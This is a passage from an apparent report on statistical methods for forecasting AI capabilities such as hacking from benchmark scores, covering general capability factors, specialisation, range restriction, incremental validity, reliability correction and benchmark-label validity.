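His evidence that models gain some skills at the expense of others is weaker, because his method would produce the same result by itself. After he subtracted the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When the five weights are nearly equal, each model's five residuals must add up to about zero, so a high residual on one benchmark requires low ones elsewhere. The average correlation should then be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, close to what he found. When he removed the time trend instead, all ten correlations were positive.

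The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and coding at 0.53. Even these correlations may not last, because the one between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the 2023–24 group to 0.13 in the next. A forecaster using one score to predict the other would have lost most of the extra information within months.

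### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

A model's size and release date don't explain why better models are better at so many things. Greg Burnham gives two possible explanations in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

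AI's history has examples that fit each account. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent account. Early language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which fits the deep account. Burnham points out that benchmark scores would look much the same whichever account is true.

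Burnham examined the variation in scores that remained after accounting for general capability. He used Epoch AI's data for benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second component, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. This pattern puzzled Burnham until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

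Burnham treats this "Claudiness" as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although training on that data might still improve other skills.

Many scores were missing from his data, and he filled each gap using the five most similar models. If a Claude model's closest matches were other Claude models, this could make the Claude family look more alike than it is. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate test questions by the abilities they require, objects that he used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. A wider set of tests might have produced different components.

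#### The software and mathematics indices

Epoch AI's separate indices for software and mathematics measure the same kind of specialisation more directly. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in one domain, with at least two benchmarks required.

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a general ECI of 155 should score 50% on it. If the model scores 62%, its capability on that benchmark is about 160, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 × 5)) = 0.62. With several benchmarks, Epoch AI finds the capability that best fits all the scores. A mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 would mean the model does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

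The domain indices can be used to compare models, but they can't show whether AI has improved faster at software than at mathematics, because Epoch AI puts them all on the same scale as the general ECI. The gap between a model's domain index and its general one also understates how specialised the model is, since the general index includes the same software and mathematics benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. The mathematics gap was closing by May 2026, and was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

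Claude's weakness on the hardest mathematics soon disappeared. Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A forecaster who subtracted a few points from every new Claude model's expected mathematics score would have underestimated Fable 5. The reversal doesn't settle the debate, since Anthropic may have trained harder on mathematics or the model may have become better at everything.

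### Comparing only similar models

A strong correlation across all models can become weak among those at the frontier, even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed. This effect, called range restriction, is familiar from university admissions, where researchers can compare entrance-exam results with later grades only for admitted students. Those students all did well on the exam, so it looks like a worse predictor than it would be across all applicants.

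If hacking scores correlate with general capability at 0.90 across all models, general capability accounts for 0.90² = 81% of the variance in hacking scores, and everything else accounts for 19%. In a group of frontier models whose general capability has a standard deviation one quarter as large, the variance due to general capability shrinks by a factor of 16, from 0.81 to about 0.05, while the other 0.19 stays the same. General capability then accounts for only about 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19) = 21% of the variance, and the correlation falls to √0.21 ≈ 0.46.

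Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula for working in the other direction:

full-range correlation = kr/√(1 + r²(k² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group and k is how many times larger the standard deviation is in the full group. With r = 0.46 and k = 4, the result is 0.90. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter all along it. Benchmark scores often break both assumptions because they flatten out near 0% and 100%.

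In this example, a forecast of a frontier model's hacking score from its general capability has the same typical error in points as before. But the errors are now large compared with the differences between the models, so the forecast is much worse at ranking them. The share of the variance that general capability doesn't explain has risen from 19% to 79%. Some of that may be skill that a coding score could detect, and some is measurement error.

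The five frontier models in OpenAI's launch tables span less than five points on the Intelligence Index, and their index scores have a correlation of −0.35 with their ExploitGym hacking scores. With so few models, this negative correlation is no reason to think that general capability makes a model worse at hacking. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about Fiction.liveBench, whose scores cover only models released since December 2024. Different benchmarks may rank models differently over such a short period.

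Range restriction might also explain part of the decline in correlations that Krakauer attributes to specialisation. The average score rose from 59% in his 2023–24 group to 80% in the next. If the later models' scores were bunched closer together near the top of the scale, the correlations would have fallen even if developers had not specialised.

The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all models in a generation have, or all lack, because it doesn't explain any differences between them. A dangerous skill that no current model has would therefore not show up in the correlations, even if it became important in the next generation.

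### Models from the same family

Most statistical formulas assume that observations are independent, but AI models often share training data, methods or even a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Two models were considerably more likely to have chosen the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were individually more accurate.

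A large table can contain much less information than it appears to. Suppose a forecaster has 40 rows and finds a correlation of 0.5 between coding and hacking scores. If the rows are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.70. But if the rows come from ten base models, each tested at four settings that give nearly identical scores, there are effectively only ten observations. The interval then runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the forecaster can't be confident that the correlation is positive.

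Near-copies can also change the estimate. *One Capability or Many?* counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate row in its main analysis. When it merged the settings of each base model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

The same caution applies to Claudiness. Five Claude models at one end of a component may all reflect a single decision by Anthropic about what to prioritise, so they don't count as five independent pieces of evidence that skill as an agent varies separately from skill at mathematics. A forecaster can guard against this by fitting the forecast on some developers' models and testing it on another developer's.

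### Training hard on one dangerous skill

Suppose a developer trains an existing model intensively to find and exploit software flaws. A forecast based only on model size would predict no improvement, because the number of parameters stays the same. A forecast based on release date would predict only the normal improvement for the months the training took. Either forecast would miss a sudden jump in hacking ability.

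In a purely deep world, the training could improve hacking only by improving the model's general ability. Mathematics and science scores would rise too, so a capability index would provide some warning. In a purely contingent world, only the hacking score would jump. The index would barely move, and a forecaster who relied on it would badly underestimate the danger. If many developers trained their models this way, each on a different skill, the general factor would weaken.

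Researchers have run milder versions of this experiment. They train a model in one domain with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and then test it in others. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found large gains in the domains used for training but limited gains elsewhere. Training on mathematics improved code, and vice versa, but neither helped much with less structured tasks. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, code and science all improved after training in other domains, while logic, simulation and table-reading improved mainly after training on those tasks. The paper attributes this to how much models already know about mathematics, code and science from their initial training, which almost any reinforcement learning helps to bring out.

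*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. Training on code could also make a model format its answers so rigidly that the scoring software could not read them on other tasks. A drop in a score after specialised training may therefore reflect formatting rather than a lost skill.

These results fit neither extreme, and none of the experiments trained a model to hack. If hacking behaves like other coding work, intensive training in it should raise coding scores and perhaps mathematics scores, with little effect on skills like persuasion. A coding score would then give some warning of a jump in hacking ability, and more than a general index would, because coding makes up only part of the index.

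The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra partly fits this pattern. Astra scored 12 points higher on ExploitGym but only 0.3 points higher on the Intelligence Index. However, it also did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, so the improvement was not confined to hacking. A forecaster would need to know what went into the training to tell whether OpenAI had trained hard on hacking or had improved some broader ability that the index measures poorly.

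## How to test whether a subscore adds information

A coding score is worth including in a forecast of hacking ability if it makes the forecast more accurate than one based on general capability alone. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity. A forecaster can calculate it from three correlations: coding with hacking, coding with general capability, and general capability with hacking.

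### Partial correlation and added variance

Suppose that, across many models, coding scores correlate at 0.85 with scores on a hacking test and at 0.90 with an index of general capability, and that the index correlates at 0.88 with the hacking test. If coding and hacking scores were related only through general capability, they would correlate at 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792. The actual correlation of 0.85 is 0.058 higher.

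Partial correlation puts this excess on the usual scale from −1 to 1. One way to get it is to predict both coding and hacking scores from the index and then correlate the two sets of residuals. A formula gives the same answer directly:

partial correlation = (a − bc)/√((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation between coding and hacking, b the correlation between coding and general capability, and c the correlation between general capability and hacking. The result is 0.058/√(0.19 × 0.2256) = 0.28.

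The added variance explained is how much R² rises when coding joins the forecast:

added variance = (a − bc)²/(1 − b²)

The index alone explains 77.4% of the variance in hacking scores, and adding coding raises this to 79.2%. The gain is 0.058²/0.19 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The two measures have different denominators, as Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a paper on nutrition research. The squared partial correlation is a share of the variance that the index leaves unexplained, while the added variance is a share of the total. In the example, coding explains 7.8% of the 22.6% of variance that the index leaves unexplained, which is 1.8% of the total. If hacking scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, adding coding reduces the typical error of the forecast from 9.5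 points to 9.1, a much smaller improvement than one might expect from a correlation of 0.85.

Small changes in the correlations also change the partial correlation a lot. If coding and hacking correlated at 0.82 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would fall from 0.28 to 0.14. At 0.75 it would be −0.20, so models that were unusually good at coding for their general capability would tend to be worse at hacking than the index predicted. Estimating the correlations precisely enough takes many models. With 40 independent models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.04 to 0.55, and a forecaster would need about 100 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of that size.

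The coding score adds more information when the range is restricted to frontier models whose general capability varies only a quarter as much. The partial correlation stays at 0.28 if the relationships are linear with even scatter, but the index explains much less of the variance, so coding's contribution rises from 1.8 percentage points to about 6.5.

### The trap of an imperfect index

These formulas treat the index as a perfect measure of general capability, but any real index also contains noise and the peculiarities of its benchmarks. Controlling for it therefore removes only part of the effect of general capability, and the rest can make coding look specially relevant to hacking when it isn't.

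Suppose a coding test, a hacking test and a general exam each correlate at 0.95 with true general capability and share nothing else. Each pair then correlates at 0.95² = 0.9025. If a forecaster uses the exam as the index, the partial correlation between coding and hacking is

(0.9025 − 0.9025²)/(1 − 0.9025²) = 0.47

The right answer is zero, because coding and hacking have no special connection. The coding score also appears to add 4.2 points of explained variance, more than twice as much as in the first example.

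The size of the error depends on how good the index is. In the table, the coding and hacking tests stay at 0.95 and only the index varies.

| Index's correlation with true general capability | Spurious partial correlation | Apparent added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.3 points |
| 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.0 points |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 4.2 points |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 10.9 points |

Even an index that correlates at 0.98 with the truth produces a spurious partial correlation of 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 in the first example.

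Psychologists and epidemiologists have long known that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder removes only part of its effect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a much noisier measure, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations, the correlation was still statistically significant after controlling for the noisy ratings.

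Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely, because a larger sample makes the spurious correlation easier to detect. In Westfall and Yarkoni's psychological examples, false positives become very common only with hundreds or thousands of people. With benchmark scores, far fewer observations are enough to make them very common, because the scores correlate so strongly. In the example with three tests, a standard significance test would wrongly show a link between coding and hacking about half the time with 20 models, and nearly nine times in ten with 40.

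The same problem undermines two other common arguments. Coding and mathematics scores can each predict hacking when the other is held constant even if both are noisy measures of one skill, so this result doesn't show that they measure separate skills. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a forecaster using this argument would wrongly infer two skills more than 65% of the time, given reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 300 observations. Similarly, a new coding test isn't necessarily better than an old one because it is a significant predictor and the old one is not. The forecaster should test the difference between them directly.

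If the quality of the coding test stays the same, a better index always reduces the spurious correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false positives are more common at moderate reliability than at low or high reliability, but Zoh and colleagues showed that this pattern appears only because the earlier analysis changed the reliability of both predictors together.

### Correcting for reliability

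A forecaster who knows the index's reliability can correct for its measurement error. Reliability is how closely a test's results agree when someone repeats it or splits it in half. In the standard theory, it equals the share of the score's variance that isn't measurement error. If the index has reliability R, dividing its correlations with coding and hacking by √R estimates what they would be if the index had no measurement error. The forecaster then uses the corrected correlations in the partial correlation formula.

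In the first example, the coding score's contribution depends heavily on R:

| Assumed reliability of the index | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.93 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | −0.25 |

At a reliability of about 0.93, coding has no special connection to hacking at all.

Reliability is hard to estimate for a capability index. Running the same benchmarks twice detects only random noise. An index made mostly of coding tests could give identical results both times and still be a distorted measure of general capability. Splitting the benchmarks at random into two halves and comparing their scores is better, because this method counts effects specific to each benchmark as error.

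The Spearman–Brown formula can be used to estimate roughly how reliable the Epoch Capabilities Index is. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, their average has a reliability of Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r). With Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73, this is 0.96 for ten benchmarks and 0.92 for four, the minimum number of usable scores a model needs to enter the index. The index isn't a simple average, so these figures are only approximate. They suggest that for models with few scores, the index may be too noisy to test whether a coding subscore adds information.

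Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which jointly estimate the measurement errors and the relationships between the underlying traits. When a trait has only one measure, they suggest trying a range of plausible reliabilities, as in the table, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

They tested the method on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Both questionnaires measure extraversion, in theory the same trait. Yet in ordinary regressions, the two extraversion scores seemed to contribute separately to predicting many of the behaviours. Once the analysis accounted for measurement error, they almost never did. Honesty-humility, which only one of the questionnaires measures, still predicted some behaviours after the correction, so the method removed spurious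 effects without removing all effects.

The correction matters most to someone who wants to know whether coding skill itself contributes to hacking. A "spurious" effect can still help someone who only wants an accurate forecast. In the example with three tests, coding serves as a second measurement of general capability, which averages out some of the exam's errors and improves the forecast by 4.2 points. Additional benchmarks of general capability would also do this. But if a developer trained a model specifically on coding, its coding score and the forecast of its hacking ability would both rise, even though its hacking ability had not changed.

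### Predicting held-out scores

Adding predictors to a forecast, even useless ones, always improves its fit to the data used to fit it. With 20 models and an index that explains 77% of the variance in hacking scores, adding a column of random numbers would raise the explained variance by about 1.3 points on average. A genuine contribution of 1.8 points would be hard to distinguish from this chance improvement.

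The usual safeguard is to test the forecast on models that were not used to fit it. The forecaster divides the models into, say, five groups and fits two formulas to four of them, one using only the general index and the other adding the coding score. The forecaster then uses both formulas to predict the hacking scores of the fifth group, repeats the process until every group has been held out once, and compares the two formulas' errors. Adding a useless predictor will usually make the held-out errors slightly larger.

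The comparison is fair only if the index leaves out the hacking test, because otherwise the baseline already contains part of the answer. Each developer's models should stay in the same group, so that near-copies don't make the forecast look better than it is. The forecaster also needs an uncertainty range for the difference in errors, which comes from repeating the comparison on many random resamples of the models.

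Held-out testing can show that a coding score improves the forecast, but not why. If the index measures general capability imperfectly, the coding score can pass the test just because it adds information about general capability.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether rising safety scores showed that AI was becoming safer or only more capable. They calculated a capabilities score for each of 26 chat models, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Llama-3 70B. The score was the first principal component of 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, which they scored so that higher meant safer.

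| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
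| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.675, so the first five "safety" benchmarks tracked general capability more closely than ordinary capability benchmarks tracked one another. QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. Scores rose with capability on tests of what a model knows about ethics, but not on tests of how it behaves. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation for each new benchmark.

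Two measures of the same property can differ greatly in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. Calibration is an example of such a property. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 0.955 because its formula also rewards accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

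The most important result for forecasting danger concerns WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its correlations with general capability were −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cyber. They are negative because more hazardous knowledge counts as less safe, so general capability predicted hazardous knowledge well in all three fields. Training compute, where Ren and colleagues could estimate it, predicted the biology scores slightly better, with a correlation of −0.91.

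Based on the squared correlations, the capabilities score leaves roughly 23% of the variance in model rankings unexplained for biology, 26% for cyber and 34% for chemistry. A biology or coding score might explain some of that variance, or the variance might be mostly noise. The study didn't calculate partial correlations, so its results don't show which. WMDP also tests knowledge rather than the ability to use it.

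The correlations may reflect how developers happened to build these models. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training, so a safety score could rise alongside capability without depending on it. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing more safety-trained models. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their most capable models, the WMDP correlations could weaken or reverse.

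Ren and colleagues agree that the correlations aren't causal and may not hold for more capable models or new safety methods. They treat the correlations as a starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models improve, and recommend measuring them again whenever training methods change. The results can also depend heavily on which models are tested. TruthfulQA was one of the benchmarks most strongly correlated with capability in their data, but it had the weakest link to the general factor of any test in Ilić's 2023 analysis. A capability index may therefore predict hazardous knowledge well for models trained in familiar ways but overestimate it for a model whose developer has deliberately removed that knowledge.

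### Benchmark labels

Forecasters choosing a subscore usually start with its label. To predict hacking ability, for example, they would look at "cybersecurity" before "history". In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels are reliable. They ran 53 models from 31 model families on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators meant to measure, using four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, such as refusal and bias. They excluded four benchmarks that no longer separated the better models from the average ones and four on which scores depended on whether models formatted their answers correctly, leaving 48 for the analysis.

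If the labels are informative, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated about as strongly as those with the same label, except for summarisation.

An analysis of individual questions led to the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted held-out answers both with one ability per model covering the pair and with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so the difference between reasoning and knowledge was no larger than the differences within reasoning.

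By contrast, benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection often had correlations close to zero or negative with others that had the same label. Separate abilities improved predictions by an average of 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label, compared with 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label. A word like "bias" can cover several unrelated things, so these results don't necessarily mean that the safety benchmarks are bad, but a forecaster can't substitute one bias or refusal score for another.

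The largest difference was between refusal, which tests whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal, which tests whether it answers harmless ones. Treating them as separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062. However, models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and a single ability can't represent an inverse relationship. A forecaster could still predict one score from the other by reversing the sign.

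Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ presents short scenes about people from different social groups and tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model can get a BBQ question wrong because it relies on a stereotype or because it misreads the question.

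The way a benchmark is scored could mislead a forecaster even more than its label. Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared label or a shared format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated, using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by another AI model. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a label. When they distinguished only AI-graded benchmarks from all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058.

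Two tests that share a format can show a misleading partial correlation. Scores on a multiple-choice coding quiz might predict scores on a multiple-choice hacking quiz, even after controlling for general capability, because some models are better at multiple-choice questions. That correlation would not help forecast whether a model can write a working exploit.

The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. But the researchers did not remove the general factor, which would make capability benchmarks correlate strongly whatever their labels. They suggest that future studies subtract the first principal component from each benchmark's scores before comparing benchmarks. Their results are good evidence against choosing a subscore by its name, but a reasoning score may still contain some information that a general index lacks.

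### Several factors against one index

*One Capability or Many?* comes closest to the test a forecaster needs. It uses scores that Artificial Analysis collected in July 2026 for twelve benchmarks. Four of these, labelled economic benchmarks, imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), and two tests of customer-service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve. The four hypotheses and their pass marks were set before the analysis.

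The models' scores on the dominant factor rose with release date (R² = 0.505). Removing the time trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15 required by the study, so this hypothesis failed. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, too wide to tell whether the true drop is above or below 15. When the analysis used one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

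This adjustment subtracts some real improvement in capability, so the remaining scores are most useful for comparing models released at about the same time.

After the adjustment, parallel analysis still found only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When the study extracted three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but no rule for choosing the number of factors supported keeping three.

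The study then removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using the five-group procedure and recalculating the factors within each round. The results are averages over the four economic benchmarks, with errors in standard deviations.

| Predictors | R² on held-out models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
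| Average of the other eleven scores | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors plus other facts about the model | 0.800 | 0.438 |

The simple average was already a strong predictor, and using three factors reduced the typical error by about 9%. The mean squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was almost the same with only one configuration of each model. Prediction clearly improved on three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

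The first of the three factors alone gave an R² of just 0.11. The analysis had probably spread general capability across all three, so the first factor no longer measured it well. A forecaster who extracts several factors should use a plain average or a one-factor solution as the baseline.

Using several factors instead of a single average improved the forecasts with both linear methods, ridge regression and elastic net, which limit the size of the coefficients to avoid overfitting. With two methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups by their scores, using three factors increased the mean squared error by 0.23 for one and 0.18 for the other. The linear results deserve more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the single average, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. But the plan hadn't specified which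 method would decide the matter, and the headline result uses the one that turned out to fit best.

The test was also easier than forecasting a new danger. When the study predicted Terminal-Bench v2.1, its predictors included a closely related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Hard. The study never removed all four economic benchmarks at once, and configurations from the same developer could appear in both the fitting and test data. None of the twelve benchmarks measures hacking or any other dangerous capability, so the small gain shows only that a general average can miss useful information.

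### Failing the structural test and passing the predictive one

*One Capability or Many?* found that the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own, yet several factors predicted them better than one index did. These results are compatible because the two tests have very different thresholds. A group of benchmarks passes the structural test only if it shares enough extra variance to stand out from chance. With 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks, a second factor needed an eigenvalue of at least 1.57, and the actual value was 0.91. To pass the predictive test, the extra information only has to reduce the errors.

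Factor analysis can find a single factor even when one subscore perfectly predicts another. As an extreme example, suppose twelve benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.79, the average in this study, except that a coding test and a hacking test correlate perfectly. The second eigenvalue would be only about 0.38, far below the threshold, because two benchmarks out of twelve contribute too little to the total variance. Parallel analysis would therefore indicate a single factor. But the coding score would predict the hacking score exactly, while the average of the ten other benchmarks would explain only about 77% of its variance. A forecaster who relied on the factor analysis alone would discard a perfect predictor.

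Forecasters should therefore give more weight to the predictive test than to the structural one. They need to predict the next model's results more accurately, and a subscore can help with that even if it doesn't measure a distinct ability. The structural test is more useful for deciding whether a new benchmark measures one.

*One Capability or Many?* recommends that benchmark developers run both tests and suggests that a benchmark that fails both mostly measures general progress over time. But the paper notes an exception when nothing else in the table resembles the new benchmark, which could easily be true of one for hacking or persuasion. The other scores then can't show what is distinctive about it, so the developer has to compare it with some outcome outside the table.

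## From scores on known tests to a forecast for a new one

A forecast of how well next year's models will hack usually has two steps. The forecaster projects the models' general capability, then converts that projection into a score on a hacking test.

### A worked example

If the best model on a capability index scored 138 a year ago and the best model today scores 150, a straight line gives 162 for next year. The forecaster can then estimate a test's difficulty and slope from models that have already taken it, and use the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to convert the 162 into a score on that test.

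Suppose the hacking test has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. Today's best model should score 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 × (150 − 160))) = 27%. Next year's should score 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 × (162 − 160))) = 55%.

An error in either step changes the forecast. If next year's best model reaches only 158 on the index instead of 162, the predicted score falls from 55% to 45%, and if it reaches 166, the score rises to 65%. If the test's true difficulty is 165, the forecast for a model at 162 drops to 43%. Neither step accounts for the possibility that a model is better or worse at hacking than its general capability suggests.

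The main advantage is that the two steps can use different data. Perhaps only a dozen models have a score on the hacking test, but hundreds have an index score, so the forecaster can estimate the trend in general capability from a much larger set. A coding score could replace the general index in the second step, but the forecaster would then have to project coding ability forward too.

### Scores near zero and near the maximum

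The forecast is poor while every known model scores near zero, because very different curves fit the same low scores. The table compares two possible curves for one test.

| Model's capability | Difficulty 180, slope 0.1 | Difficulty 160, slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 160 | 12% | 50% |
| 170 | 27% | 88% |

If the test has 50 tasks and the best existing model is at 140, both curves predict that this model solves about one task and that weaker models usually solve none. The data therefore can't show which curve is right, yet for a model at 170 one curve predicts a weak hacker and the other a very strong one. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested forecasts based on training computation and similarly found that prediction required some existing progress on the benchmark.

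All-or-nothing scoring is part of the problem. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack works 0.6% of the time. At 80% per step it works 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. A test that gives credit for each completed step would show the improvement from 60% to 80% long before the model could reliably finish an attack.

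A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.8 points on the capability index, while a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to 11 points. A couple of errors in the answer key could therefore hide a large difference between models. It is easy to forecast that a stronger model will also score near 100%, but that forecast doesn't help anyone judge how dangerous the model is.

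Saturation also affects the tests used as predictors. If every frontier model scores above 95% on a science exam, the exam can't help rank them on hacking, even if the ability it measures matters for hacking. A forecaster needs predictors on which current models still differ, and a target on which at least some have begun to succeed.

### Early results

The 2023 study covered 36 model sizes from 11 model designs. Epoch AI hid the scores of the models trained with the most computation and predicted them from the rest. For whole collections of tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for models trained with up to ten times as much computation. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half of those forecasts were within 10%, but some were much further off. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually resembles a single task more than a broad collection, so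 the error in forecasting its score would probably be larger than 6 points.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted model performance from the top three principal components of benchmark scores instead of from training computation. They used about 100 publicly available models, and the first component accounted for roughly 80% of the variance in the scores. They used scores on simpler tests, in which models only answer questions, to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal.

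This result was encouraging for predicting hacking from ordinary benchmarks. But the test covered only the second step of the forecast, because GPT-4 already existed and had benchmark scores. The agents were also from 2023 and 2024 and could do far less than current ones.

### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested both steps together in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by comparing six methods. Each method started from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. It then either predicted benchmark scores directly or first predicted a measure of general capability and used that to predict the scores. The measure was either the first principal component of other benchmarks or the model's user rating from Chatbot Arena.

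They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, using only older models to predict newer ones. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next. They then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| Measure of general capability | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
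|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Estimating general capability as an intermediate step reduced the error by about a third when the forecast started from release date, but increased it greatly when the forecast went from training computation to the Arena rating. Each period had few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about errors a year or more ahead.

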